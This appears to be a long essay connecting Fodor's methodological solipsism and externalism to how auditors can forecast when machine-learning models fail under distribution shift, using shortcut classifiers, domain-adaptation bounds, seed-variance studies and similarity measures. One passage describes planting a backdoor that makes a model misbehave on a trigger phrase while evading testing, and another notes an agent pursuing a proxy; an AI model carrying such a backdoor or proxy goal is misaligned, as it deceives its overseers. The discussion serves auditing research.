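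Research on vision is a harder case for Fodor. David Marr published a computational theory of human vision in 1982, and Burge argued that the theory classifies visual states partly by features of the environment. If Burge was right, a respected psychological theory already did what Fodor had advised psychologists not to attempt. Segal and Frances Egan dispute this interpretation of Marr. *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?* (Egan 1991) describes individualism, the doctrine Burge was attacking, as the view that physically identical people are also psychologically identical. Whether or not Marr's theory conflicts with individualism, it relied on regularities in the environment, and Marr didn't need a finished physics to use them.

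### Do causal powers depend on surroundings?

Fodor restated the case in 1987 in a form that doesn't depend on the prospects of the other sciences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, the argument first assumes that mental states cause behavior by virtue of their content. What a thing can cause depends only on its intrinsic properties, those it would have in any surroundings. Wide content isn't intrinsic, so mental states must also have a narrow content, which Oscar and his twin share.

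The second step is the controversial one. The internalist argues that Oscar and his twin have the same causal powers, even though Oscar gets water when he turns on a tap and his twin gets XYZ, because we have to compare their powers in the same place. An astronaut on the Moon can easily lift a hundred-kilogram weight, but that doesn't make her stronger than someone who can't lift it on Earth. If Oscar and his twin changed places, each would get what the other had been getting.

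Burge agrees that causes act locally but denies that this settles how to classify them. Even if a surgeon could successfully replace a heart with a similar organ whose function is to pump waste, biologists would have good reason to count the two as different organs, because they identify an organ's powers relative to its normal environment.

Ron McClamrock developed this into a general point about the sciences. Two stretches of DNA with the same chemical structure can be different genes if they sit at different places on the chromosomes. Of two identical valves in an engine, one can let fuel in while the other lets exhaust out. He thinks beliefs and desires may also depend on their surroundings in this way. If Oscar is in Chicago and wants to drive to Cleveland, we can predict that he will end up traveling east, even if he doesn't yet know the way, because he will use maps and road signs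 and ask for directions. On Twin Earth, the city called "Cleveland" might lie to the west, so Oscar's twin could set out in the same internal state and end up traveling west.

Fodor's test gives a different result here, because Oscar would also have gone west if he had started on Twin Earth. McClamrock answers that the contexts we should compare depend on what we are studying. If we move a stretch of DNA to a place where it codes for something else, we no longer have the same gene. They disagree about how to count causal powers. Whoever is right, someone who knew everything in Oscar's head, but not where Cleveland was or what the signs said, could not have predicted that he would go east.

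In *Semantic Externalism and the Mechanics of Thought*, Figdor (2008) describes Christopher Peacocke's view that content explains relational properties of events. For example, when someone reaches for a cup, we may want to know why the hand moved towards the cup, and not only why certain muscles contracted. An internalist can explain the contractions from the inside and then add the position of the cup, which is enough for a single occasion. But if the person's perception tracks the cup, we can also say that the hand would have moved to the left if the cup had been on the left, which we can't learn from an account of one set of contractions.

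Figdor herself objects to inferring from computation that wide content has no causal role. That inference depends on the assumption that all the brain's structural properties are intrinsic. She argues that we have no good scientific reason to believe this, since the environment may help determine what kind of structure a part of the brain is. She concludes only that the computational model of the mind allows wide content to be a cause, and that scientists would have to find out whether it is one.

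Fodor also softened his position. Bielecka (2017) explains in *Semantic Internalism Is a Mistake* that by 1987 he was separating methodological solipsism from a weaker principle he called methodological individualism. Solipsism forbids classifying mental states by their relations to other things. The weaker principle allows it if the relation affects what the states can cause. Being a planet, for example, depends on a relation to a star and affects what a body might bump into.

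The dispute then turned to why being a thought about water is not like being a planet. Fodor and David Chalmers answered that the connection between a thought's object and the resulting behavior is usually conceptual, not causal, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*. For example, Oscar's drink counts as a drink of water simply because the glass contains water, so his thought didn't have to cause anything extra. Lynne Rudder Baker objected that Fodor's new argument either fails to exclude wide content or excludes every relational property, including those the sciences already use.

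### What became of narrow content

If Oscar and his twin share a narrow content, it should be possible to say what it is. It can't be "water is wet", because the twin has never had a thought about water. Stephen Stich objected early on that Fodor's method of sorting thoughts assigns the same content to thoughts that seem to be about different people, such as one person's thought about Jimmy Carter and their twin's thought about the Jimmy Carter of another planet. He also objected that it treats a robot's states as just as suitable for a computational theory as our own, even if the robot's "beliefs" made no sense to us. He concluded that psychologists should keep the form of thoughts and drop their content. He later added, in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, that narrow content sorts mental states too coarsely for a serious scientific psychology.

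Others thought Fodor had understated the case for narrow content. Brook, in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, remarks that narrow content is intuitively plausible, because our thoughts seem to stay with us whatever our surroundings. But in his later work Fodor held that a concept gets its content from "informational" relations to things in the environment, and Bielecka reports that by 2008 he had rejected narrow content in favor of wide content.

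Fodor's formality condition can be kept without narrow content, because a process can respond only to the form of a representation even if everything the representation means depends on the world. A neural network can therefore be described in terms of its numbers, without reference to the world, or in terms of what those numbers stand for, which requires such reference. An auditor who labels a direction "cow" has given the second kind of description, a wide one, even if all the evidence for it came from probing the network.

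### Is failure a kind of behavior?

Fodor's claim that narrow states explain behavior depends on a restricted sense of "behavior," as he acknowledges. In a footnote, he uses the example of Elizabeth in *Pride and Prejudice*, who is rude to Darcy early in the novel and so insults the man she later marries. A psychological theory might explain why she was rude to Darcy, but it couldn't be expected to explain why she insulted her future husband. "You can't have explanations of everything under every description," Fodor writes. He thinks evidence should decide which descriptions reveal an orderly connection between behavior and its causes, and he expects these to be some of the descriptions under which the behavior is intentional.

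Davis (1987), in *Individualism and Theories of Action*, works out which descriptions this leaves. We can say that a man moved his body in a certain way, or that he did something he intended as taking an aspirin for his arthritis, but not that he took an aspirin for his arthritis, since that presupposes that aspirin and arthritis exist. Davis points out that limiting psychologists to the permitted descriptions would radically revise what they do.

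He also argues that Burge's example is a problem for both kinds of description. Suppose the man rubs his thigh because he believes he has arthritis there. If he had grown up in the other community, he would have rubbed it in the same way but could not have had that belief, because nobody there has the concept of arthritis. If we count this as the same action in both situations, the belief seems not to have caused it. If we count it as two different actions, then behavior can vary while everything inside the person stays the same. Describing the action by its intention doesn't help, since in the other community he couldn't have intended to relieve arthritis either.

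Davis's argument assumes that an action could not have had a different cause, and he acknowledges that Fodor never adopted that principle. Fodor could also reply that the same fully opaque belief causes the man's rubbing in both communities, the belief he would express by saying "I have arthritis in my thigh". But Fodor then couldn't use the ordinary description of what the man believes.

The same restriction applies to the prediction about John. "He will call on his neighbor" presupposes that he has a neighbor, so strictly, Fodor can predict only that John will do what he takes to be calling on his neighbor. The difference between the two predictions is hardly noticeable while John is right about who lives next door, but it matters when he is wrong.

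Fodor doesn't discuss failure in the 1980 paper, but he would probably decline to explain behavior described as failure. He excludes knowledge from psychology because it depends on truth, and a mistake depends on truth in the same way. "The network returned 'camel'" is a narrow description of an output, while "the network mislabelled a cow" also implies that there was a cow. At the end of the paper, Fodor imagines that he is wrong about how many games the baseball pitcher Robin Roberts won, and says that the reasons for such a mistake would be merely biographical. Winograd's program was wrong about everything in its surroundings, but for Fodor's purposes this was not a fact about its behavior.

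Some failures have a narrow description. A program might contradict itself or stop running. A person might notice that a plan hasn't worked, as John does when nobody answers the door. How he represents that outcome can help explain what he does next. A shortcut often fails without any such sign. The cow classifier could return "camel" for a cow on a beach the same way it does for a camel in a desert.

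Failures under distribution shift can be very orderly, but the regularity depends on the inputs as well as the model. A classifier that relies on the background will go wrong on most cows photographed on sand. If it were used only on cows in pastures, it would hardly ever fail, although nothing inside it would be different. So although Fodor leaves it to the evidence to show which descriptions are orderly, the orderliness of these failures is not enough to readmit failure as a description of the classifier alone.

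Bielecka makes a similar complaint about animals. She argues that if we describe a predator's states only narrowly, we can't say that it made a mistake while hunting. With a narrow theory, we can predict that the frog will snap at the pellet, but we can't count the snap as an error. A defender of Fodor could accept this and say that the psychologist's job is to predict the snap, while someone else checks whether there was a fly. That is consistent with the 1980 paper, which allows that representations can be true or false. But to predict when the frog will go wrong, we also need to know how its internal state relates to flies and pellets, and Fodor thought psychologists had no practical hope of making a science of that relation.

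## What a forecast of failure has to contain

Predicting when a frog will mistake a pellet for a fly takes some knowledge of pellets as well as of frogs. Similarly, an auditor predicting a model's failures may need to know about the world as well as the model. How much depends on what the auditor wants to predict. "Will the cow classifier fail on beaches?" could ask for any of four forecasts: what the classifier will return for a particular photograph, whether that answer will be right, how often it will be wrong in a certain place, or in which places it will often be wrong.

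### Four forecasts

To forecast the output for a given photograph, the auditor needs only the model. The output is f(x), where x is the photograph and f is the function the network computes, so the auditor can run the network. Agents are harder to forecast because their later inputs can depend on their earlier actions. If an agent searches the web, for example, its second input comes from the results of its first search, so the auditor also needs the web, or a good imitation of it, to forecast anything after the first step.

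To forecast whether the output will be right, the auditor also needs the correct answer, y, because the same label can be right for a cow and wrong for a perfect cardboard copy of it. Forecasting whether the output will be right is already forecasting failure, which Fodor's restricted sense of "behavior" leaves out.

An error rate covers a whole environment instead of one photograph. Let Pₑ(x, y) be the probability of meeting input x with correct answer y in environment e. The error rate is the total probability of the pairs that the model gets wrong:

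Rₑ(f) = Σ Pₑ(x, y), summed over all pairs where f(x) ≠ y

So the auditor needs to know how inputs and correct answers go together in that environment, and a large collection of photographs from it isn't enough. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) considered someone who has the model and knows both the full training distribution and exactly how often each input will appear in the new setting. They proved that, without further assumptions, this person can work out the model's accuracy only if those facts also determine which answers go with which inputs there. It follows that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

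Unlabelled data may not be enough to predict a model's accuracy in a new setting. Suppose every photograph shows a cow or a camel, but a model receives only the background. Half of the training photographs show grass and half show sand, and 95% of the grass pictures contain cows while 95% of the sand pictures contain camels. In a new unlabelled collection, 80% of the pictures show grass. Two kinds of shift are consistent with this, and they imply different accuracies for a model that always returns "cow". If grass and sand go with the same animals as often as before (covariate shift), the model would be right 77% of the time. If cows are more common but each kind of animal stands on grass as often as before (label shift), it would be right 83% of the time.

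To forecast which environments will cause failure, the auditor needs to know how environments can vary. Arjovsky and colleagues define a model's out-of-distribution risk as its worst error over a set of environments:

R^OOD(f) = max Rₑ(f), over all environments e in the set E_all

Invariant Risk Minimization considers a set of environments that contains hypothetical conditions as well as observed ones, and could even include environments where we switch off the Sun. In one example, a quantity X₁ influences Y, and Y influences X₂. A model could predict Y quite well in two training environments by multiplying X₂ by about 0.95 in one and 0.98 in the other. But if something sets X₂ to a million, the model will predict a value close to a million regardless of Y. Only the rule that relies on X₁ alone keeps its error finite across the whole set. The rule based on X₂ is a concern only if something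 could push X₂ that far, and studying the model won't settle whether anything could.

Their training method, invariant risk minimization, looks for features that have the same relation to the correct answer in every training environment. As *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) stresses, this works only if the shortcuts vary between those environments, so it too depends on an assumption about how environments differ.

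### Three models with the same score

Suppose that cows and camels are equally common, and that in training the background matches the animal 95% of the time, with cows on grass and camels on sand. Three models classify the pictures. The shape-based model uses the animal's shape and is right 95% of the time in every environment. The grass-based model returns "cow" if there is grass and "camel" otherwise. The green-based model returns "cow" if the ground is green and "camel" otherwise. In the training pictures, grass is always green and sand never is.

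Let m be the probability that the background matches the animal. The grass-based model is right exactly when it does, so its accuracy is m. For the green-based model, we also need g, the probability that grass is green, and s, the probability that sand is. It gets a cow right with probability mg + (1 − m)s and a camel right with probability m(1 − s) + (1 − m)(1 − g). Averaging these gives its accuracy:

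½ + ½(2m − 1)(g − s)

In training, g is 1 and s is 0, so this comes to m, and all three models score 95%. The scores separate in other environments:

| Environment | Shape-based | Grass-based | Green-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: background matches 95% of the time, grass is green | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Background matches 30% of the time, grass is green | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Background matches 95% of the time, grass is brown | 95% | 95% | 50% |
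| Background matches 30% of the time, grass is brown | 95% | 30% | 50% |

The grass-based model does much worse than a coin toss when the background matches only 30% of the time. The green-based model always returns "camel" when the grass is brown and the sand isn't green, so it gets every camel right and every cow wrong.

The grass-based and green-based models agree on every training picture, so no test on such pictures could tell them apart. An auditor who thought the green-based model tracked grass would forecast 95% on brown pastures where the background usually matches, which is 45 points too high. On brown pastures where the background rarely matches, the same mistake would make the forecast 20 points too low.

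Half of the photographs show grass whatever the match rate m is, because as fewer cows stand on grass, more camels do. The grass-based model therefore returns "cow" for half of the pictures both in training and when the background matches the animal 30% of the time. If its internal features also respond only to the background, their activations will be high and low as often as before. An auditor who monitored only outputs and activations would then see no change, although accuracy had fallen from 95% to 30%.

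This is a problem for methods that estimate accuracy from a model's confidence, such as Average Thresholded Confidence, proposed by Garg and colleagues. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out familiar examples below it equals the model's error rate on those examples. It then estimates the new error rate as the share of new inputs below the same threshold. Across image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But if the grass-based model is equally confident about sand whichever animal is standing on it, the method will still estimate 95%. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that every method, including theirs, must fail on some shifts.

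*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turns the cows and camels into a formal test problem. The background matches the animal with probability 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99 in three environments, and the signal from the animal is a hundred times smaller than the signal from the background. The accuracy of a model that used only the background would vary by just four points across these environments, which would give little warning that it could score 30% in another.

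The worst case for the grass-based model depends on which values of m are possible. If m always lies between 0.9 and 1, the model's accuracy never drops below 90%, which may be acceptable, but the same model's accuracy can drop to zero if m can take any value.

### The argument for tracking

These cases suggest an argument that forecasting a model's failures requires knowing what its features track. A model fails when its output doesn't match the world, and a distribution shift changes which states of the world go with which inputs. A forecast of failure therefore has to include which states go with which inputs in the new environment, at least for the aspects of the input that drive the output. Knowing this means knowing what the model's features track.

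The first premise is hard to dispute for an image classifier, because a label is wrong only if the picture shows something other than what the label names.

The premise about shifts is false as stated, because covariate shift leaves the correct label for every whole photograph unchanged. The shift changes the relation between the background and the animal, as with the cow on the beach. We should therefore restrict the premise to the features a model relies on. A drop in m from 0.95 to 0.3 then counts as a change for the grass-based model but not for the shape-based one.

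Under this restriction, the auditor needs much less information to calculate the error rate. Suppose the output depends on the photograph only through one feature, r, which is either high or low. The auditor can then calculate the error rate from Pₑ(r, y), the probability of each combination of feature value and correct answer. Pₑ(r, y) consists of four numbers, whereas Pₑ(x, y) has one for every pairing of a possible photograph and label. For the grass-based model, where the two animals are equally common, the single number m is enough.

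The last step, from these probabilities to tracking, is the doubtful one, because someone can know the four probabilities without knowing what the feature tracks, and knowing what it tracks isn't enough to derive them. Someone could take a thousand labelled photographs from a beach, count how often the feature is high for cows and for camels, and calculate the error rate without knowing whether the feature tracks grass or green. Someone else might know that it tracks grass but be unable to calculate the error rate because they don't know how often cows stand on grass in the new place.

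If the feature tracks grass across a range that includes the new environment, then Pₑ(r, y) equals Pₑ(grass, y), so the auditor can get these probabilities from a different source. A farmer could estimate how many of the cows in a district are on grass, and the auditor could work out an error rate from that estimate without any photographs.

### What an internalist can reply

An internalist could object that the argument adds something a forecast doesn't need. The formula for the error rate contains only f, which is a narrow description of the network, and Pₑ(x, y), which is a description of the environment that covers photographs and animals but none of the network's features. Together they determine every mistake the network will make and how often it will make it. On this view, we could work out what a feature tracks from f and Pₑ(x, y), but we could also predict the errors without doing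 so.

The objection is correct that predicting failure does not, in principle, require a description of what features track. The result that Garg and colleagues proved fits this well, because the fact their imagined forecaster lacks is about how answers relate to inputs, not about features. But the objection doesn't support methodological solipsism, because Pₑ(x, y) is about the world. An internalist who needs it has accepted that a narrow description is not enough to predict failure, and disagrees only about what to add.

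Nobody has Pₑ(x, y) for a place where nobody has taken any photographs. Usually people have only a description in words, such as "the grass there is brown by July, and the cows wander down to the sand". The function f takes pixels as input, so the auditor can't run it on that sentence. To make a forecast from the sentence, the auditor has to know which of the details in it affect the model's output. If the background matches the animal 30% of the time and the grass is brown, "this feature tracks grass" leads to a forecast of 30%, and "this feature tracks green" leads to 50%. Claims about what a feature tracks summarize how the network responds to images, and they use the same vocabulary that people use to describe places, so the auditor can use them before any sample from the new environment exists.

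The internalist might answer that the auditor can make a sample by using image-editing software to turn grass brown or put a cow on a beach, then run the network and count its mistakes. This is often the best approach, and it doesn't require labeling any features. But the auditor still has to decide what to edit. The new place might differ from the old one in its light, fences, breeds, ear tags or type of camera, and there isn't time to try every combination. A hypothesis about what the features track helps the auditor choose where to begin. The edited pictures may also differ from real ones in ways that affect the network.

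Both sides could end up doing the same experiments. An auditor who turns the grass brown and sees the feature drop learns something about f and also learns that the feature doesn't track grass. The two sides differ in how far they generalize from the result. A claim about tracking covers environments that nobody has simulated, which makes it useful but also means it can be badly wrong.

An auditor with a labelled sample from the new environment can estimate the error rate there without any of this. With 400 labelled photographs from the place where the background matches 30% of the time, the auditor could count the grass-based model's errors and would usually get its accuracy to within five percentage points.

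### A ceiling on error after a shift

Learning theorists have tried to limit how badly a model can do after a shift without knowing which features it uses. The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They define a domain as a distribution over inputs together with a rule that assigns the correct labels. The source domain, S, is where the training data come from, and the target domain, T, is where people will use the model. Their bound holds for every model f in a given class, such as all the classifiers that a certain network could implement, on tasks with two possible labels:

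ε_T(f) ≤ ε_S(f) + ½d(S, T) + λ

The term on the left, ε_T(f), is the model's error rate in the target domain, which is what the auditor wants to know.

ε_S(f) is its error rate in the source domain. An ordinary test on held-out, labelled data will estimate it.

The divergence, d(S, T), measures how much the source and target inputs differ in ways this class of models can detect. Any two models in the class disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two fractions for any pair. Estimating it requires photographs from both places but no labels. Ben-David and colleagues began with a more familiar measure, the largest difference in probability that the two domains give to any set of inputs. They replaced it partly because nobody can estimate it accurately from a finite sample without knowing more about the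 distributions.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single model in the class achieves. Unlike the earlier terms, it depends on the correct answers in the target domain.

To prove the bound, let f* be the model with the lowest combined error. The target error of f is at most the target error of f* plus the rate at which f and f* disagree in the target domain. By the definition of the divergence, that rate is at most ½d(S, T) higher than their rate of disagreement in the source domain, which is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these up, the target error of f is at most ε_S(f) + ½d(S, T) + λ, where λ is the sum of the source and target errors of f*.

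All three terms on the right depend on the world. The source error depends on the part of it that the developers have already sampled. The divergence depends on what kinds of input the target domain produces. λ depends on whether one rule can give the right answers in both domains. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) describes λ as a measure of how far the relation between inputs and labels differs between the domains, and notes that it is zero if both domains have the same labelling rule and the class contains that rule. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) adds that quantifying λ usually takes at least some labelled target data. Without such data, people have to assume that λ is small.

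To work out the bound for the cows and camels, we assume that the class contains only the three models and that the shape-based model's mistakes are independent of the background. We use the environment where the grass is green and the background matches 30% of the time. In training, the shape-based and grass-based models disagree on the 9.5% of pictures where exactly one of them is right. In the new environment they disagree on 68%. The gap is 58.5 points, so half the divergence is 0.585. The shape-based model has an error of 0.05 in each domain, so λ is 0.10. The bound is therefore 0.05 + 0.585 + 0.10 = 0.735.

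This upper bound of 73.5% applies to all three models, but the true error rates are 5% for the shape-based model and 70% for the other two. The bound is close to the true error of the two models that fail, but too loose to be useful for the shape-based model, and it can't be used to tell which models will fail. Only the source error depends on the particular model. The divergence and λ are properties of the whole class, so any two models with the same source error get the same bound.

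Ben-David and colleagues proved the theorem to find out when a classifier trained in one domain can be expected to work in another. They point out that if λ is large, no classifier in the class does well in both. But an auditor who has to choose between two models with equal scores also needs to know what each model responds to.

The bound also tends to be loose for realistic classes. If the class contains one model that can tell the source photographs from the target ones perfectly and another that always gives the same answer, the divergence reaches its maximum of 2. Half of that is 1, so the ceiling on the error rate is at least 100%. Telling pastures from beaches is easy, so this could well happen here. Estimating the divergence from a finite sample adds another term,

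4√[(2V log(2n) + log(2/δ)) / n],

where n is the number of unlabelled examples from each domain and δ is the accepted risk that the bound is wrong. V is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which its models can assign every possible combination of labels. With a V of 1,000, a million examples from each domain and a 5% risk, this term alone comes to about 0.68.

### Predicting new behavior without looking inside

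Many researchers think an auditor has to look inside a model to predict what it will do in new conditions. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on the computations inside neural networks, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write that accurate prediction in new scenarios is difficult, "arguably impossible", without understanding a model's internals. They note that the review combines the views of more than two dozen researchers, who don't necessarily all agree with everything in it.

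A finite set of tests can't cover behavior that appears only in circumstances nobody foresaw. For example, someone can give a model a backdoor by training it to misbehave when a certain phrase appears and to act normally otherwise. Testers who don't know the phrase could run a million prompts and see nothing unusual, but someone who studied the network might find the mechanism that responds to it.

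Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove a version of this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They imagine an observer who has watched an agent in one environment and wants to predict its choices in another. They assume that the agent has an internal model of the world, that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the first environment, and that the agent always chooses whatever the model predicts will work best.

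In their example, the agent chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 to make as many patients healthy as possible. Blood pressure, which has two levels, also affects the outcome. Doctors want to use the agent on new patients who take a second drug that fixes everyone's blood pressure at the level that 40% of patients had in training. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that agree exactly on everything the observer has seen. In the first, treatment 1 will work for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the second, treatment 1 will work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. The agent will prescribe treatment 1 if it has the first model and treatment 0 if it has the second, and the observer can't tell which it has.

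Among the 40% of patients who already had that blood pressure, treatment 1 worked for all and treatment 0 for half, which gives treatment 1 an advantage of 20 points as a share of all patients. But nobody has observed the other 60% at that blood pressure. In the worst case, treatment 0 would work for all of them and treatment 1 for none, making treatment 1 40 points worse overall. The observer can rule out a treatment only if its known disadvantage is larger than any advantage it could have among the other patients. Past behavior is therefore more informative if the new condition was already common in training, and data from several environments also help.

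Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer who knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, can't rule out any decision by the agent. The same is true if the agent is pursuing a proxy for the recorded outcome and the observer knows nothing about how the two are related. A model that relies on a shortcut poses a similar problem, because the observer can't tell from its training score what the model is responding to.

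This is a strong result about what anyone can infer from records of past behavior, but weaker support for the claim that internals are indispensable, because an auditor often has more than records. An auditor who can put the agent in a simulated ward and give the simulated patients the second drug can watch what the agent prescribes. The theorems apply when nobody has thought of the second drug or nobody can simulate it convincingly.

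There is also evidence that observing a model from the outside can predict quite a lot. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rated 16,108 test questions on 18 scales for what they demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a subject. They tested 15 language models and used the ratings to predict which questions each model would get right. Roughly, if a question demands level 4 on some scale and the model has only reached level 2, they predict failure. They report that this method, which doesn't use the models' internals, predicted better than methods based on the questions' text, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

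"Arguably impossible" is therefore too strong a description of predicting how often a model will succeed at new tasks of a familiar sort. But the ratings of Zhou and colleagues mostly measure how hard a question is, and people recognize a cow on sand as easily as a cow on grass. One of their scales measures how unusual a question is, so the beach might affect that rating. Still, it isn't obvious that the scale would distinguish the shape-based model from the grass-based one without test results on mismatched pictures.

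Sharkey and colleagues favor interpretability-based methods but acknowledge that these did not yet outperform methods that treat the model as a black box, and that proving how a large model will behave was well beyond the field. There had been some success on small networks. For example, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, used attention patterns recorded on familiar data to predict which rule a network would follow on unfamiliar data.

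An auditor who already has the input can run the model and see the output without understanding how it works. Internals should help most with inputs that nobody has collected or thought of, because they may show what the model would respond to. But an auditor can't get the correct answers or the range of environments from internals. Sharkey and colleagues themselves mention an argument that whether an interpretation is correct can depend on the context in which people build or use the model. An auditor with a complete mechanistic account of the grass-based model would know that it returns "camel" for every picture without grass, but would still have to find out how often cows stand on sand where someone plans to use it.

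## Why models that look alike can fail differently

An auditor who knows how often cows stand on sand still has to find out whether a given model relies on the sand. Testing every model is slow, so it would help if the results for one model also held for similar models. How well the results transfer depends on what the models have in common.

### Three kinds of likeness

Two models are most alike when they have identical weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Such copies return the same output for the same input, provided that any random choices, such as the choice of the next word, also come out the same. They can still fail at different rates, but only because their environments differ. If a hospital group installed one X-ray classifier at two sites and it made more mistakes at the second, the cause would have to be a difference between the sites. The copies are like Oscar and his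 twin, who are the same inside but get different liquids from the tap.

Models with the same test score are alike in a much looser sense, because the score doesn't show which examples each model got right. Two models that each score 84% could disagree on as many as 32% of the examples.

It also isn't obvious when two scores should count as the same. Researchers usually vary the seed, a number that starts the random-number generator and so determines things like the initial weights and the order of the training examples. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe with different seeds and tested the resulting models on 1,000 questions. The choice of questions alone could move a score by 3.4 points either way, and the variation between training runs was about twice as large.

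The test set can also exaggerate the differences between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports that when BERT was trained 1,000 times on one task, its error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs. The paper estimates that this would fall to 0.21 points with an unlimited supply of test examples. For a larger version of BERT, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation between those runs was real.

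Finally, two models can have similar internal activity, meaning that their layers respond to the same inputs in similar patterns. Whether they count as similar depends on the measure, and a measure can miss a difference that affects how the models behave in a new environment.

### A hundred versions of BERT

The best-known experiment on models with equal scores comes from McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times, meaning they trained it further, to decide whether the first of two sentences entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

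On held-out examples from the training source, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Any two models gave the same answer on 93.1% of the examples on average. Models with similar scores but unrelated mistakes would agree on about 71% to 73%. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and wrong on another 526.

The researchers then tested the models on HANS, a collection of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words, which gives the wrong answer for "The baker thanked the nurse" and "The nurse thanked the baker". On pairs with the subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%. Guessing would give 50%. All 100 models scored between 93% and 98% on pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer, so the models that did better on the swapped pairs weren't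 just rejecting more pairs of every kind.

Other failures hardly varied between models. When the first sentence was passive, as in "The nurse was thanked by the baker", and the second was "The nurse thanked the baker", accuracy ranged from 0% to 4%. An auditor who had tested just one of these models could have predicted the accuracy of the other 99 well on passive sentences but badly on swapped ones.

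The 100 models shared nearly all their starting weights. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models would vary even more if someone also repeated BERT's pretraining.

### Underspecified training

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the pretraining seed also matters. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Arbitrary details such as the seed then determine which model the developers get.

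They illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, D the average number of days they stay infectious, I the number of people infected, S the number still susceptible and N the population. Then

dI/dt = βI(S/N) − I/D

Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. Early case counts can be used to estimate that difference, but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 5 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 both give growth of 10% a day, but infections would peak at about 6% of the population with the first pair and 30% with the second. Someone fitting the model to early data could get either forecast, depending on where the search for the best values began.

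To look for the same problem in image classifiers, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, on the ImageNet photograph collection with different random seeds. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Scores on the ordinary photographs didn't reliably predict which copies would do better on the pixelated ones.

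The seed can also affect how much a model relies on a particular shortcut. The team trained five BERT models from scratch and fine-tuned each one 20 times to work out what a pronoun refers to. The resulting 100 models had accuracies between 96.0% and 96.5%. The team then gave them sentences in which a pronoun could refer to someone identified by profession, measured how far the pronoun's gender swayed the answer, and correlated this influence with the share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation was 0.26 for one model and 0.51 for another, and a model's accuracy on the pronoun task was almost no help in predicting its correlation.

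D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, where the best possible model for the training data has to use the shortcut. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they believe are cancerous. The marks may reflect things the doctor knew that the photograph doesn't show, so a model that ignored them would score worse. Retraining with another seed shouldn't help, because any model would score better by using the ink. In the underspecified case, several rules score about equally well on the training data, and different runs can end up with different ones. The passive sentences in HANS look more like structural failure and the swapped ones more like underspecification, although nobody has shown that handling passives correctly would have made a model score worse in training.

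Recent work extends these experiments to models that generate text. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released 45 new training runs of the Pythia family of language models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes. Apart from a few outliers, training went much the same way across seeds. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) tests ten Pythia runs at each of two sizes. Researchers fine-tuned every model on text that linked invented people to cities and cities to countries, then asked questions that required combining two of these facts. The text stated both facts but never combined them for the people in the questions. Scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 among the smaller models and from 0.30 to 0.54 among the larger ones. The result shows that the problem also occurs in models other than BERT, but because these models are small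 and the task is artificial, it doesn't show how large the problem is in the biggest current systems.

### Measuring similarity on the inside

If equal scores can hide such differences, comparing the models' activations might reveal them. A widely used measure is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. To calculate it, we choose a layer in each network and run both networks on the same inputs. For each network, we make a table with a row for every input and a column for every neuron, then subtract each column's average. If the tables are X and Y, the simplest version of the measure is

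CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The entries of XᵀY show how strongly each neuron in one network varies with each neuron in the other. The denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1. CKA is high if the two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. It doesn't matter which neuron does what, or whether the layers have the same number of neurons.

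CKA gives most weight to whatever varies most, which may not be what determines the output. Suppose two networks classify X-rays, and the layer we compare has two directions in each. The first direction varies with the brightness of the scan in both networks and has a variance of 1. The second has a variance of only 0.09. It varies with the state of the lungs in one network and with a hospital's mark in the other. Half of the patients are ill, the mark agrees with the state of the lungs on 95% of the training scans, and brightness is unrelated to either. The lungs and the mark then have a correlation of 0.9, and

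CKA = (1 + (0.09 × 0.9)²) / (1 + 0.09²) ≈ 0.998

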